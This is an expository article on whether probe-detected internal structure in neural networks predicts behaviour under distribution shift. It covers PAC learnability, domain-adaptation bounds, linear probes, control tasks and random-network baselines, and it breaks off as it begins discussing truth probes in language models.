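# Learnability versus generalisation: what a model's learned internal structure says about its behaviour beyond the training data

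## Learning a structure, reading it out, using it and generalising with it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives good answers on a set of examples, and the network often acquires internal structure that nobody designed. For instance, Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, represents the state of the board in its internal numbers. Researchers find such structure by fitting a simple classifier, called a probe, to those numbers. They disagree about how much can be inferred from the structure about the model's behaviour on new kinds of data. Nobody can test a model on every input it will meet, so evidence from inside the network would be very useful if it supported predictions about untested inputs. A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced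 the training data and the process that produces the new data. Correct behaviour after such a shift is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

Suppose a classifier is trained to label pictures "square" or "circle", and in its training pictures every square is red and every circle is blue. It could learn to classify by shape or by colour, and either rule would make no errors on those pictures. The rules disagree on a red circle, which the shape rule labels "circle" and the colour rule labels "square". We can't tell from the training data which rule the network has learned, and more pictures of the same kind would not help, because the rules agree on all of them.

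When several functions fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to choose some kinds of function over others, determines which one it learns. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no single bias chooses the right function in every such case. If the task was meant to be about shape, colour is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not after the data distribution shifts.

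### "Learnable" in the sense of learning theory

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, formally defined learnability. The learner sees a finite number of examples drawn from a probability distribution D and outputs a rule. A class of rules is learnable if some algorithm, in polynomial time, finds a nearly correct rule with high probability, whichever rule in the class is the true one and whatever D is. The modern version has separate tolerances for the error of the output rule (ε) and for the chance that an unlucky sample misleads the learner (δ), which is why it is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Valiant used one parameter for both and noted that two would be more precise.

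The definition measures error under the same distribution D that supplied the examples. Valiant illustrates this with an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn holds ten types in unknown proportions. By his formula, about 2,900 draws are enough to be 99% confident that any types missing from the sample together make up less than 1% of the urn. This guarantee holds whatever the proportions are, but only for the urn the marbles were drawn from.

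For a finite class H that contains a perfect rule, this many examples suffice:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

*COS 511*, the notes of a Princeton course on machine learning theory (Schapire and Xi, 2008), proves the formula in a few lines. A rule is bad if its error under D exceeds ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and gets m independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

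For a class of about a million rules (|H| = 2^20), with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61, so (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε is about 370 examples. With 99% confidence, any rule in the class that fits 370 random examples from D perfectly is wrong on at most 5% of further examples from D. In the coloured-shapes case, the shape rule and the colour rule both fit the examples perfectly and have zero error under D, which never produces a red circle.

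Schapire and Xi call the bound very loose, useful for seeing how the quantities relate but not for the actual numbers. For example, a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so at the same tolerances the formula gives about 440 million examples. Yet much larger networks learn to classify handwritten digits well from tens of thousands.

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks usually use "learnable" in a looser sense, to mean that training on particular data produces a particular structure. This describes one training procedure and one distribution, whereas the PAC definition covers all distributions. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) point out in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that an algorithm can generalise well on one distribution even when the class of rules it picks from is not learnable in the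 PAC sense, because learnability also requires success on much harder distributions.

Their informal argument starts from a classifier that does very well on a simple distribution. They build a harder distribution, with half its probability on the original data and half on a fixed set of m points with flipped labels. Some rule in the class fits this mixture almost perfectly. But a learner that has seen only m examples will probably have missed at least a quarter of the flipped points, and it gets about half of those wrong, so its error is roughly 1/16 however large m is. Valiant had already given a reason to expect non-learnable classes to be common. If good cryptography exists, some functions that are easy to compute cannot be learned from examples in reasonable time.

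Formal unlearnability is therefore no reason to doubt that a particular network has learned a particular structure. Learning in either sense still concerns a single source of data.

### Error when the source of the data changes

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took up the case of two sources. Their running example is a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then has to serve a new user, who receives different mail. A domain, for them, is a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function. The source domain supplies the training data and the target domain supplies the new data. Leaving out a term for estimation from finite samples, their bound for any rule g in a class H is:

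target error of g ≤ source error of g + ½d + λ

The quantity d measures how far apart the source and target distributions are, based on how often rules in H disagree with each other. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs of rules in H. The other quantity, λ, is the combined error of the best joint rule, which is the rule in H with the smallest sum of source error and target error.

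The derivation uses the triangle inequality twice. Let g* be the best joint rule. The target error of g is at most the target error of g* plus the rate at which g and g* disagree on target inputs. That rate differs from their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½d. The disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of the source errors of g and g*. Adding these bounds shows that the target error of g is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of g*.

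In the coloured-shapes example, suppose H contains only the shape rule and the colour rule, and shape is the correct answer. The two rules agree on every training picture but disagree on every red circle. If the new data are all red circles, ½d is 1. The shape rule is right in both domains, so λ is 0. The bound on the target error is then 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which no classifier's error can exceed. If only one new picture in ten is a red circle and the rest look like the training set, ½d is 0.1. The colour rule's error is also exactly 0.1, so the bound cannot be tightened without more information. The bound is also 0.1 for the shape rule, which makes no errors.

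A small source error therefore doesn't guarantee a small target error, because it controls only one of the three terms in the bound. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the second term without labels, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The third depends on target labels, which the learner typically lacks, so they have to assume that some rule does well in both domains. If no such rule exists, for example because the new user marks as spam everything the old users wanted to keep, training on the source alone is hopeless. The second term is also likely to be large for large neural networks, since a flexible class will contain some pair of rules that agree on the training data and disagree nearly everywhere else. A network may still do well after a shift, but a guarantee that it will has to come from something other than training error, such as facts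 about which rule the network learned.

A model can handle one kind of shift and fail on another. One kind is a broken correlation, where two features that went together in training no longer do. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) gives the example of training photographs that mostly show horses at pasture, so a model may struggle with a horse that isn't on grass. Another kind is a new combination of parts that each occurred in training but never together; handling these is called compositional generalisation. The red circle is an example of both kinds, since red and round were each familiar. Inputs can also be longer or larger than those in training. *H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models represent tree structures, fits its probes on trees of depth 1 to 2 and tests them on trees of depth 3 to 4. Inputs can also come from parts of the input space that training hardly covered,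 such as board positions that no sensible player would reach. Finally, in a new task the question changes, though the inputs may stay the same. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, this changes the labelling function, so λ can be large even if the two sets of inputs are indistinguishable.

### Activations, probes and world models

To find out which rule a network has learned, one can look at what it computes on the way to its answer. A network works in layers. For each input, a layer produces a vector h of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers, its activations, and passes it on. A linear probe predicts some property of the input from these numbers alone:

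prediction = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with one weight per activation, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. The experimenter fits w and b on examples for which the property is known, without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. For several classes they used softmax(Wh + b), which computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities. A property is decodable if a probe recovers it on new data of the same kind as the probe's training data.

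Whether a probe can decode information from a layer depends on how easily the probe can read it, as well as on whether the layer contains it. A later layer cannot hold information about the input that an earlier layer lacked. Yet when Alain and Bengio put probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error at naming the object fell from 99% on a downsampled version of the input layer to 31% at the last block.

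They pooled each channel of a layer over the whole image before fitting the probe, so the probe on the input had only three numbers, one per colour channel, which must explain part of the fall. The steady improvement through the later layers is still striking, because nothing in the training objective requires the middle layers to be readable by a linear classifier.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) lists practical reasons why researchers prefer linear probes. They are easy to fit, easy to compare between layers, and hard to mistake for a network that solves the task by itself. But a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. Probes for syntax, for example, need a quadratic geometry.

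For categories, the score of a probe is its accuracy. For quantities it is usually R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. Suppose four objects sit at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.2, 1.8, 3.1 and 3.9. The squared errors sum to 0.10 and the squared deviations from the mean sum to 5, so R² is 0.98. If a change in the pictures then adds 3 to every prediction, the probe still puts the objects in the right order, but R² drops to −6.22. A low R² after a shift can mean that the information is gone, or only that the probe's constant b no longer fits.

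Probes trained on the coloured shapes can also fail. Suppose a network's activations are two numbers, the first for shape (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and the second for colour (+2 for red, −2 for blue). The training pictures are all red squares, at (1, 2), or blue circles, at (−1, −2). A "shape" probe that separates these two points by the widest margin has weights proportional to (1, 2). On a red circle, at (−1, 2), its score is −1 + 4 = 3, so it returns "square". The network represents the circle's shape correctly, but the probe relies mostly on colour because it learned from the same pictures, in which shape and colour always occur together.

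In this toy network each property has a linear representation, meaning a direction in activation space that encodes it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that probe scores are weak evidence even that such a direction exists. They drew points from a square, passed the two coordinates through a fixed random transformation into 256 numbers, and fed those to a small network. When the network's weights were random and untrained, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² near 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. A weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth quantity.

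Their remedy is to run the prediction backwards as well, from the coordinates to the activations. In the untrained network the coordinates accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the activations. In a network of width 1,024 trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, they accounted for over 99%. Kutluozen and colleagues reserve the name "linear world model" for this second situation, in which the activations are close to a linear function of the variables that generated the data:

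activations = W·(generating variables) + constant + small remainder

"World model" by itself has no settled meaning. As they point out, people apply it to the learned simulators of reinforcement learning and to video generators, and often claim to have found one based on a linear probe. In a fuller sense, which is the useful one for questions about behaviour, a world model is an internal state that tracks the process behind the data, together with rules for how that state changes. For a board game, the state is the position and the rules determine how each move changes it. The equation above covers only the state.

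### Four claims and their tests

A paper that reports structure inside a network may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The structure is learned: training on the data produces it. | Fit the same probe to the trained network and to an untrained copy with random weights, and compare. |
| The structure is decodable. | Score the probe on held-out data of the same kind. |
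| The structure is used: changing it inside the network changes the output in the matching way. | Intervene: edit the activations while the network is running and observe the output. |
| The model behaves correctly after a shift. | Give the model shifted data with known answers and score its outputs. |

Being able to decode a structure from a model does not show that training produced it. Besides the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, an early experiment by Alain and Bengio demonstrates this. They put probes on an untrained digit classifier and found that the error fell from 8% to 2% through layers with random weights. The comparison with an untrained copy is meant to detect such cases.

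Even if training produces the structure, behaviour can still go wrong. Suppose the readout of the two-number network, the map from activations to an answer, uses only the second number, colour. The first number still encodes shape for every picture, including red circles, and a probe with weights (1, 0) reads it without error. But the network calls every red circle a square because its output does not depend on shape.

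If the readout now adds the two numbers, a red square scores 1 + 2 = 3. Flipping the shape number from +1 to −1 lowers the score to 1, so shape affects the output in the right direction. But the score is still positive, so the answer is still "square". An actual red circle also scores −1 + 2 = 1 and gets the same wrong answer. An experiment should therefore report how much an intervention changes the output and whether that is enough to change the answer.

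A network can still misclassify figures even if its readout depends on shape alone. The layers that compute the shape number may rely on a cue that works for large figures but fails for small ones. They would then assign −1 to a small square, and the readout would turn that value into the answer "circle". Interventions on large figures would still give the expected results. A world model can also fail over time, because its rules for how the state changes can be accurate for twenty moves but drift after forty.

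A model behaves correctly on shifted data if it computes the right state there and the readout turns that state into the right answer. Most probing and intervention experiments check these two conditions on the training distribution instead. *H-Probes* is a partial exception, since it tests its probes on deeper trees and reports causal evidence separately. It also suggests why distances between nodes should be preserved better on deeper trees than absolute depth: distance can be worked out from the nodes' relative positions, whereas depth needs a stable reference to the root. Such results show whether the state is still right, but the model's answers have to be measured separately.

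Some structural conditions do imply generalisation, at least for a limited kind of shift. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) contrasts decodability with linear factorisation, in which the activations for a red circle are the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "circle". The paper shows that if this factorisation holds exactly, two combinations per concept value can be enough for a linear readout to handle all the others. With ten shapes and ten colours, this could mean 20 combinations out of 100. However, the factorisation must also hold for the 80 unseen combinations, and a high probe score on the 20 seen ones does not establish that.

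## How linear structure arises in training and what a linear probe detects

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, a token being a word or part of a word. Nothing in that task mentions directions in activation space, yet linear probes often succeed on the models it produces. One reason lies in the last step of the computation. The model turns a context x into a vector of activations h(x), and it has an output vector u(y) for every possible token y. The probability it gives to a token is

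P(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. In a comparison of two tokens Z(x) cancels, and the log of the ratio of their probabilities is h(x)·(u(y₁) − u(y₂)). The log-odds between any two tokens are therefore a linear function of the final activations.

### From odds between tokens to directions for concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) extended this from pairs of tokens to concepts. In its model of text, a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies every token. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes the concept of royalty but leaves gender open until the next token, "king" or "queen". A concept is linear if changing it alone always moves the output vector u in the same direction. If gender is linear, for example, u(king) − u(queen) is parallel to u(man) − u(woman).

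Suppose the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. For a model that has learned these odds, h(x)·(u(king) − u(queen)) and h(x)·(u(man) − u(woman)) must have the same value in every such context. The two difference vectors are therefore the same, except for any component orthogonal to h(x) in all of these contexts.

This condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, which is a strong assumption for language. For example, a text about Victorian Britain makes "queen" more likely than "king" without making "woman" more likely than "man". But Jiang and colleagues found linear structure in simulations even when they chose the dependencies between concepts at random, so they looked for a further cause in the training procedure.

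They found it in the contexts that do settle gender. In those contexts, the wrong token should have zero probability. The model computes probabilities with exponentials, which can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps widening the gap between the two tokens' scores. Many directions for u(king) − u(queen) would widen this gap. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error, converges on the direction that separates "male" contexts from "female" ones by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts, not on the pair of tokens, so u(king) − u(queen) and u(man) − u(woman) point in increasingly similar directions as training continues. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, with the context vectors held fixed. A second theorem covers the case where both sets of vectors change, provided they start at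 right angles and with equal lengths. It shows that the context vectors also align with the same direction.

In the simulations, with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The pattern was weaker in the language model LLaMA-2, where difference vectors for the same concept were partly aligned and those for different concepts were nearly at right angles.

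The theory assumes that the model has learned the relevant probabilities, which takes data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied about two dozen factual relations, such as a country's capital, in OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and in the older GPT-J. For each relation, they estimated one linear map, plus a constant, from the activations for the subject ("France") to the final activations that yield the object ("Paris"). They scored the map by how often an edit based on it switched the model's answer to another object from the same relation.

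This score correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training text, more strongly than with the frequency of either alone. It averaged above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It made little difference when in training a relation passed this threshold. Merullo and colleagues did not experimentally vary the frequencies, and three models are too few to say how the threshold depends on model size.

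In some of their cases, the model's accuracy did not match the strength of the linear structure. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and the linear map scored 44%, but the larger OLMo named the constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples in the prompt. Partway through training, the map scored 65% on foods and their countries of origin, while the model's accuracy was 42%. That gap closed later, and in the finished model the two measures differed by 11 percentage points on average.

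The quality of the linear maps is linked to term frequency closely enough that Merullo and colleagues could use it alone to predict how often a term had appeared in the training data. When they fitted the predictor on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, its predictions were within a factor of ten for 65% of terms, against 42% for a predictor based on the model's output probabilities. Linear structure is therefore good evidence about what the training data contained, but that is different from evidence about how the model handles other kinds of data.

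### Circles, timelines and maps

Many properties take more than two values. The months of the year, for example, form a circle in the activations of language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from word counts. The derivation starts with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. In these models, the dot product of two word vectors approximates a normalised co-occurrence score, which is high if the words appear together more often than expected by chance.

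Suppose the score for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and March have the same score as June and August. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table of scores unchanged. The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. Since word embeddings learn the largest eigenvectors, a month at position x on a loop that runs from −1 to 1 gets a vector proportional to

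(a₁cos πx, a₁sin πx, a₂cos 2πx, a₂sin 2πx, …)

If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by σ, then aₙ² is close to 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²). With σ = 1, the first pair of waves carries about 3.7 times the variance of the second. A plot of the two directions with the most variance therefore shows a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in other dimensions. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading directions are slow waves across the map.

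A linear probe can recover a position from such vectors because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On a long, evenly spaced loop, the best probe on the first pair of waves has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. R² rises to 0.83 with the first three pairs and 0.94 with the first ten. The probe can therefore construct an estimate of the position even if the activations contain no single number that represents it.

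To test how much the circle depends on direct co-occurrences between months, Karkada and colleagues deleted them all from the Wikipedia counts. With "May" left out of the analysis, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words also reflect the seasons. For example, "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" more with August. The deletion affects only the 144 entries for pairs of months, whereas the seasonal pattern extends across much of the vocabulary and dominates the leading eigenvectors. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

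The proofs concern word embeddings. Large language models show matching shapes, but they also adjust to context in ways the theory doesn't cover. Other symmetries give other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the result and applies it to chords in Bach's chorales, whose co-occurrence is roughly unchanged when they are transposed or inverted. A circle or a map inside a model is therefore roughly what we should expect from the statistics of its training text. These statistics explain why the structure is learnable, but not what the model does with it.

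The best-known maps of this kind predate the explanation. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places and events through Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of each name. For the largest model, R² on held-out names was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Small neural network probes did hardly better than linear ones.

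Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a model without any map could produce the high scores. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, which indicates whether a city is in that country. If the probe weights each direction by the country's latitude, it will place every city at the centre of its country. The geography would come from the labels used to fit the probe.

They tested this by leaving whole countries, states, boroughs or periods out of the probe's training data. They measured proximity error, which for each name is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own prediction is. The proximity error expected by chance is 0.5.

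| Held-out block (largest model) | Error with the block in the probe's training data | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|
| Countries of the world | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US states | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York boroughs | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Centuries (historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |

The probe for dates lost little accuracy. The probe for world places still did much better than chance, but its error more than doubled because, as the maps show, it tended to put held-out countries in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents space and that the probe memorises the conversion to human coordinates. They could not rule out that the model instead has a hierarchy of features for membership in continents, regions and countries. They also warned that a model may not use the information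 a probe can decode from it.

### When training provably recovers the variables

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove for one training method, LeJEPA, that the network's activations contain the world's variables in linear form. LeJEPA trains a network to produce similar activations for two related views, such as two nearby frames of a video. A network could meet this goal alone by giving the same output for every input, so LeJEPA also requires the activations over the whole data set to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with independent components of variance 1.

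The theorem needs strong assumptions about the world. A list of hidden variables z, such as positions and colours, generates each observation through an unknown process that may be highly nonlinear. The variables are independent of one another and Gaussian, and the second view comes from the first by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·noise

where the noise is also Gaussian and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The network's output has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. Under these conditions every network that minimises the LeJEPA objective outputs the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection.

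The proof splits each output, as a function of the hidden variables, into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has correlation ρ between the two views, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while an output that is half linear and half quadratic by variance has 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. The Gaussian requirement fixes the variance of the outputs, so bringing the two views together is equivalent to maximising this correlation. Any nonlinearity lowers it, so the best outputs are linear. The outputs must also be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which leaves only rotations and reflections of the hidden variables.

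Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and the same distribution for both views, only Gaussian variables guarantee a linear result. With other distributions, the best representation can preserve the order of a variable's values but distort the spacing between them.

Real training reaches the optimum only approximately. If the alignment loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the outputs are exactly uncorrelated with unit variance, the mean squared distance between the outputs and a rotated copy of the variables is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.06, summed over all variables. The bound applies to an average over the training distribution, so a network can satisfy it and still be badly wrong about states that are rare in training but may be common after a distribution shift.

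Most networks in use were trained with other objectives, on data whose source nobody can describe this exactly. The evidence that they have linear structure is usually a probe score, and a high score has several possible explanations.

### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task from its own labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 tags (such as singular noun) to each word in a sentence. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences. There is no linguistic regularity in these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They then defined

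selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily have come from memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units gave 97.2% on the real task and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which restrains a network by randomly disabling units during training, did not help consistently.

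Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Later work questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural task because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always has the same tag, and the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore suggests that success on random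 tags may not be due entirely to the probe, since the representation may make memorising easier. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which reflects the effort needed to reach the final accuracy as well as the accuracy itself.

Researchers still use controls, but design them to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning into another computation will lead to a right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to right answers more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50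 cases, by 0.28 on average for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What a random network already provides

A control task can show that a probe is too powerful, but not whether training put the structure into the network. Kutluozen and colleagues give a general argument for why a linear probe succeeded on their untrained network.

A network with d random units can be treated as a sample from an unlimited supply of such units, each computing some function of the input with values between −K and K. If a variable equals a weighted average over the whole supply, the same weighted average over the d sampled units estimates it with an expected squared error of at most K²R²/d. Here R² bounds the mean square of the weights and is larger for variables that are harder to build from these units. For k variables the bound is kK²R²/d. With k = 2, K =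 1 and R = 3, it is 0.18 for 100 units and 0.018 for 1,000. A linear probe can use these weights, so a wide enough random network will pass a linear-probe test for these variables.

The width needed depends on the data. Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels, on drawings of scenes with four people and two animals, and probed for the twelve coordinates of their positions. The model summarises an image in 768 numbers. The probe recovered the positions from these numbers with a mean R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Part of that gap came from the probe's settings. When they tuned the penalty on the probe's weights for each network, the random network's score rose to 0.66. Most of the remaining difference was in the positions of the small animals. Training clearly contributed, but reporting 0.88 without the random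 baseline would have exaggerated how much.

### How much of the activations the variables explain

A probe that does better on a trained network than on a random one does not show how the trained network arranges the information. Kutluozen and colleagues define a linear world model as one whose activations are a linear function of the variables plus a small remainder. The remainder must be uncorrelated with the variables, and its variance can be at most σ² times that of the linear part, so a smaller σ² makes the definition stricter. In other networks, the variables are readable but make up a small part of a much larger, curved structure. A probe can score perfectly on either kind of network, so they propose further tests.

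Reverse predictivity measures how well the variables predict the activations. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the variables explains. Suppose there are ten activations, each with variance 1. The first two are the variables themselves, and the other eight are uncorrelated with them. A linear probe can recover the variables exactly from the first two activations, so the forward R² is 1. The variables explain only 2 of the 10 units of variance, so the reverse R² is 0.2. The other eight activations could even be nonlinear functions of the same variables. For example, if z is a zero-mean Gaussian variable, z² is determined by z but uncorrelated with it.

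The maximum possible reverse score depends on how the variance is spread. In this example no two directions contain more than 2 of the 10 units of variance, so 0.2 is the highest score that two variables could reach. If the other 8 units all lay along one direction, two variables could explain 9 of the 10, and a score of 0.2 would be poor. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the score as a fraction of this maximum.

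Spectral concentration measures how closely the variables align with the directions in which the activations vary most. It takes as many of these leading directions as there are independent variables, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of variance in each that a linear function of the variables explains. The transfer test fits a probe in one condition and applies it in another, so the scenes come in two drawing styles, one underwater and one set in the American West, with the same underlying layout of variables.

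In the simulation, where the true variables are known, the tests showed differences that did not appear in the forward scores. The trained network had a reverse R² of 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it, while its forward R² was 1 in both cases. Kutluozen and colleagues expected this, because a readout needs large weights to extract a variable from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training moves the variables into the directions with most variance.

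DINOv3-B/16 fell well short of that standard:

| Measure (mean over positions and drawing styles) | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², summary vector | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R², summary vector | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration, summary vector | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within one style, averaged image patches | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation across styles, averaged image patches | 0.65 | 0.23 |

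Training raised the reverse score about ninefold, but most of the variance in the representation had no linear relation to the positions. In the underwater style, the trained model scored 0.35 relative to the ceiling and the random one 0.05. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). A model can therefore have a better probe score even though the probed variables account for a smaller share of its representation, perhaps because larger models also represent more other things.

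The correlations across styles are more encouraging than the raw errors. They measure whether predicted positions rise and fall with the true ones, regardless of scale. Before rescaling, the R² of the transferred probe on the summary vector was −58.8. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled its predictions using half of the images in the new style, R² was 0.16 for transfer one way and 0.31 for the other. The probe's directions partly carried over to the new style, but using the probe there required new labels.

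Results also varied between properties. On drawings of a single face, a probe fitted on part of the range of face sizes predicted sizes outside that range with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a network with random weights. For skin hue, the same kind of test gave a negative R² with both networks.

A random network can also pass some of these tests. In the simulation, when the probe was fitted near the centre of the square and tested further out, the widest random network had an R² of 0.89. In ResNet-50, an older image classifier, random weights transferred better between the two drawing styles than trained ones (0.46 against 0.27). On a benchmark of single objects against plain backgrounds, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.67 with random weights and 0.11 with trained ones. Position, size and colour account for most of the variation between such pictures, and raw pixels alone scored 0.84,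 so a network whose representation merely stays close to its input will do well. This is why Kutluozen and colleagues say that a low score can rule out a linear world model of the chosen variables, but a high score cannot establish one.

Low scores can also mislead, because the reverse and spectral tests are linear and based on variance. A property encoded in a low-variance direction adds little to the score even if the model depends on it, and superposition, the encoding of more concepts than there are dimensions, can make the forward probe fail too. Curved representations also score lower. Suppose the activations form a perfect circle, as the leading directions for the months do. The reverse R² is only 0.30 if we describe position on the circle by a single number from −1 to 1, but 1 if we use its sine and cosine. Kutluozen and colleagues also found that in two of six comparisons on standard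 benchmarks, a different coding of the variables changed whether the trained or the random network scored higher.

They still expect the part of the representation that a probe ignores to matter once the data change. They predict, but have not yet tested, that if a representation fails these tests, edits along its probe directions will work on familiar data and become less reliable on new combinations and after a shift in the data.

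## Whether a probe keeps working on new kinds of data

A probe's success or failure on new data does not show whether the model succeeds or fails on that data, because either can fail without the other. In the coloured-shapes example, a probe can misread a red circle that the network classifies correctly, or read its shape correctly when the network gets it wrong.

It helps to compare three measurements: the old probe's score on the new data (the transfer test), the score of a fresh probe trained on the new data (the retraining test), and the accuracy of the model's own answers. If transfer fails but retraining succeeds, the property is still decodable, and the old probe had the wrong direction or threshold. This partly happened when Kutluozen and colleagues moved probes between drawing styles. If retraining fails too, this kind of probe can no longer decode the property at that place in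 the network, though the information may be elsewhere.

A probe can fail on new data because it learned some other feature that correlated with the target property in its training data. It can also fail because the model encodes the property differently in a new context, or because superposition mixes the property with concepts that were absent from the probe's training data. Most of the evidence on the first two causes comes from probes for truth.

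### Truth directions and the word "not"

Several groups have trained probes to tell whether a statement being processed by a language model is true, in the hope of building a lie detector. An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell was accurate on plain statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated why in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of numbers, along with negated versions of the first two kinds. They read the activations of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, mostly at the full stop.

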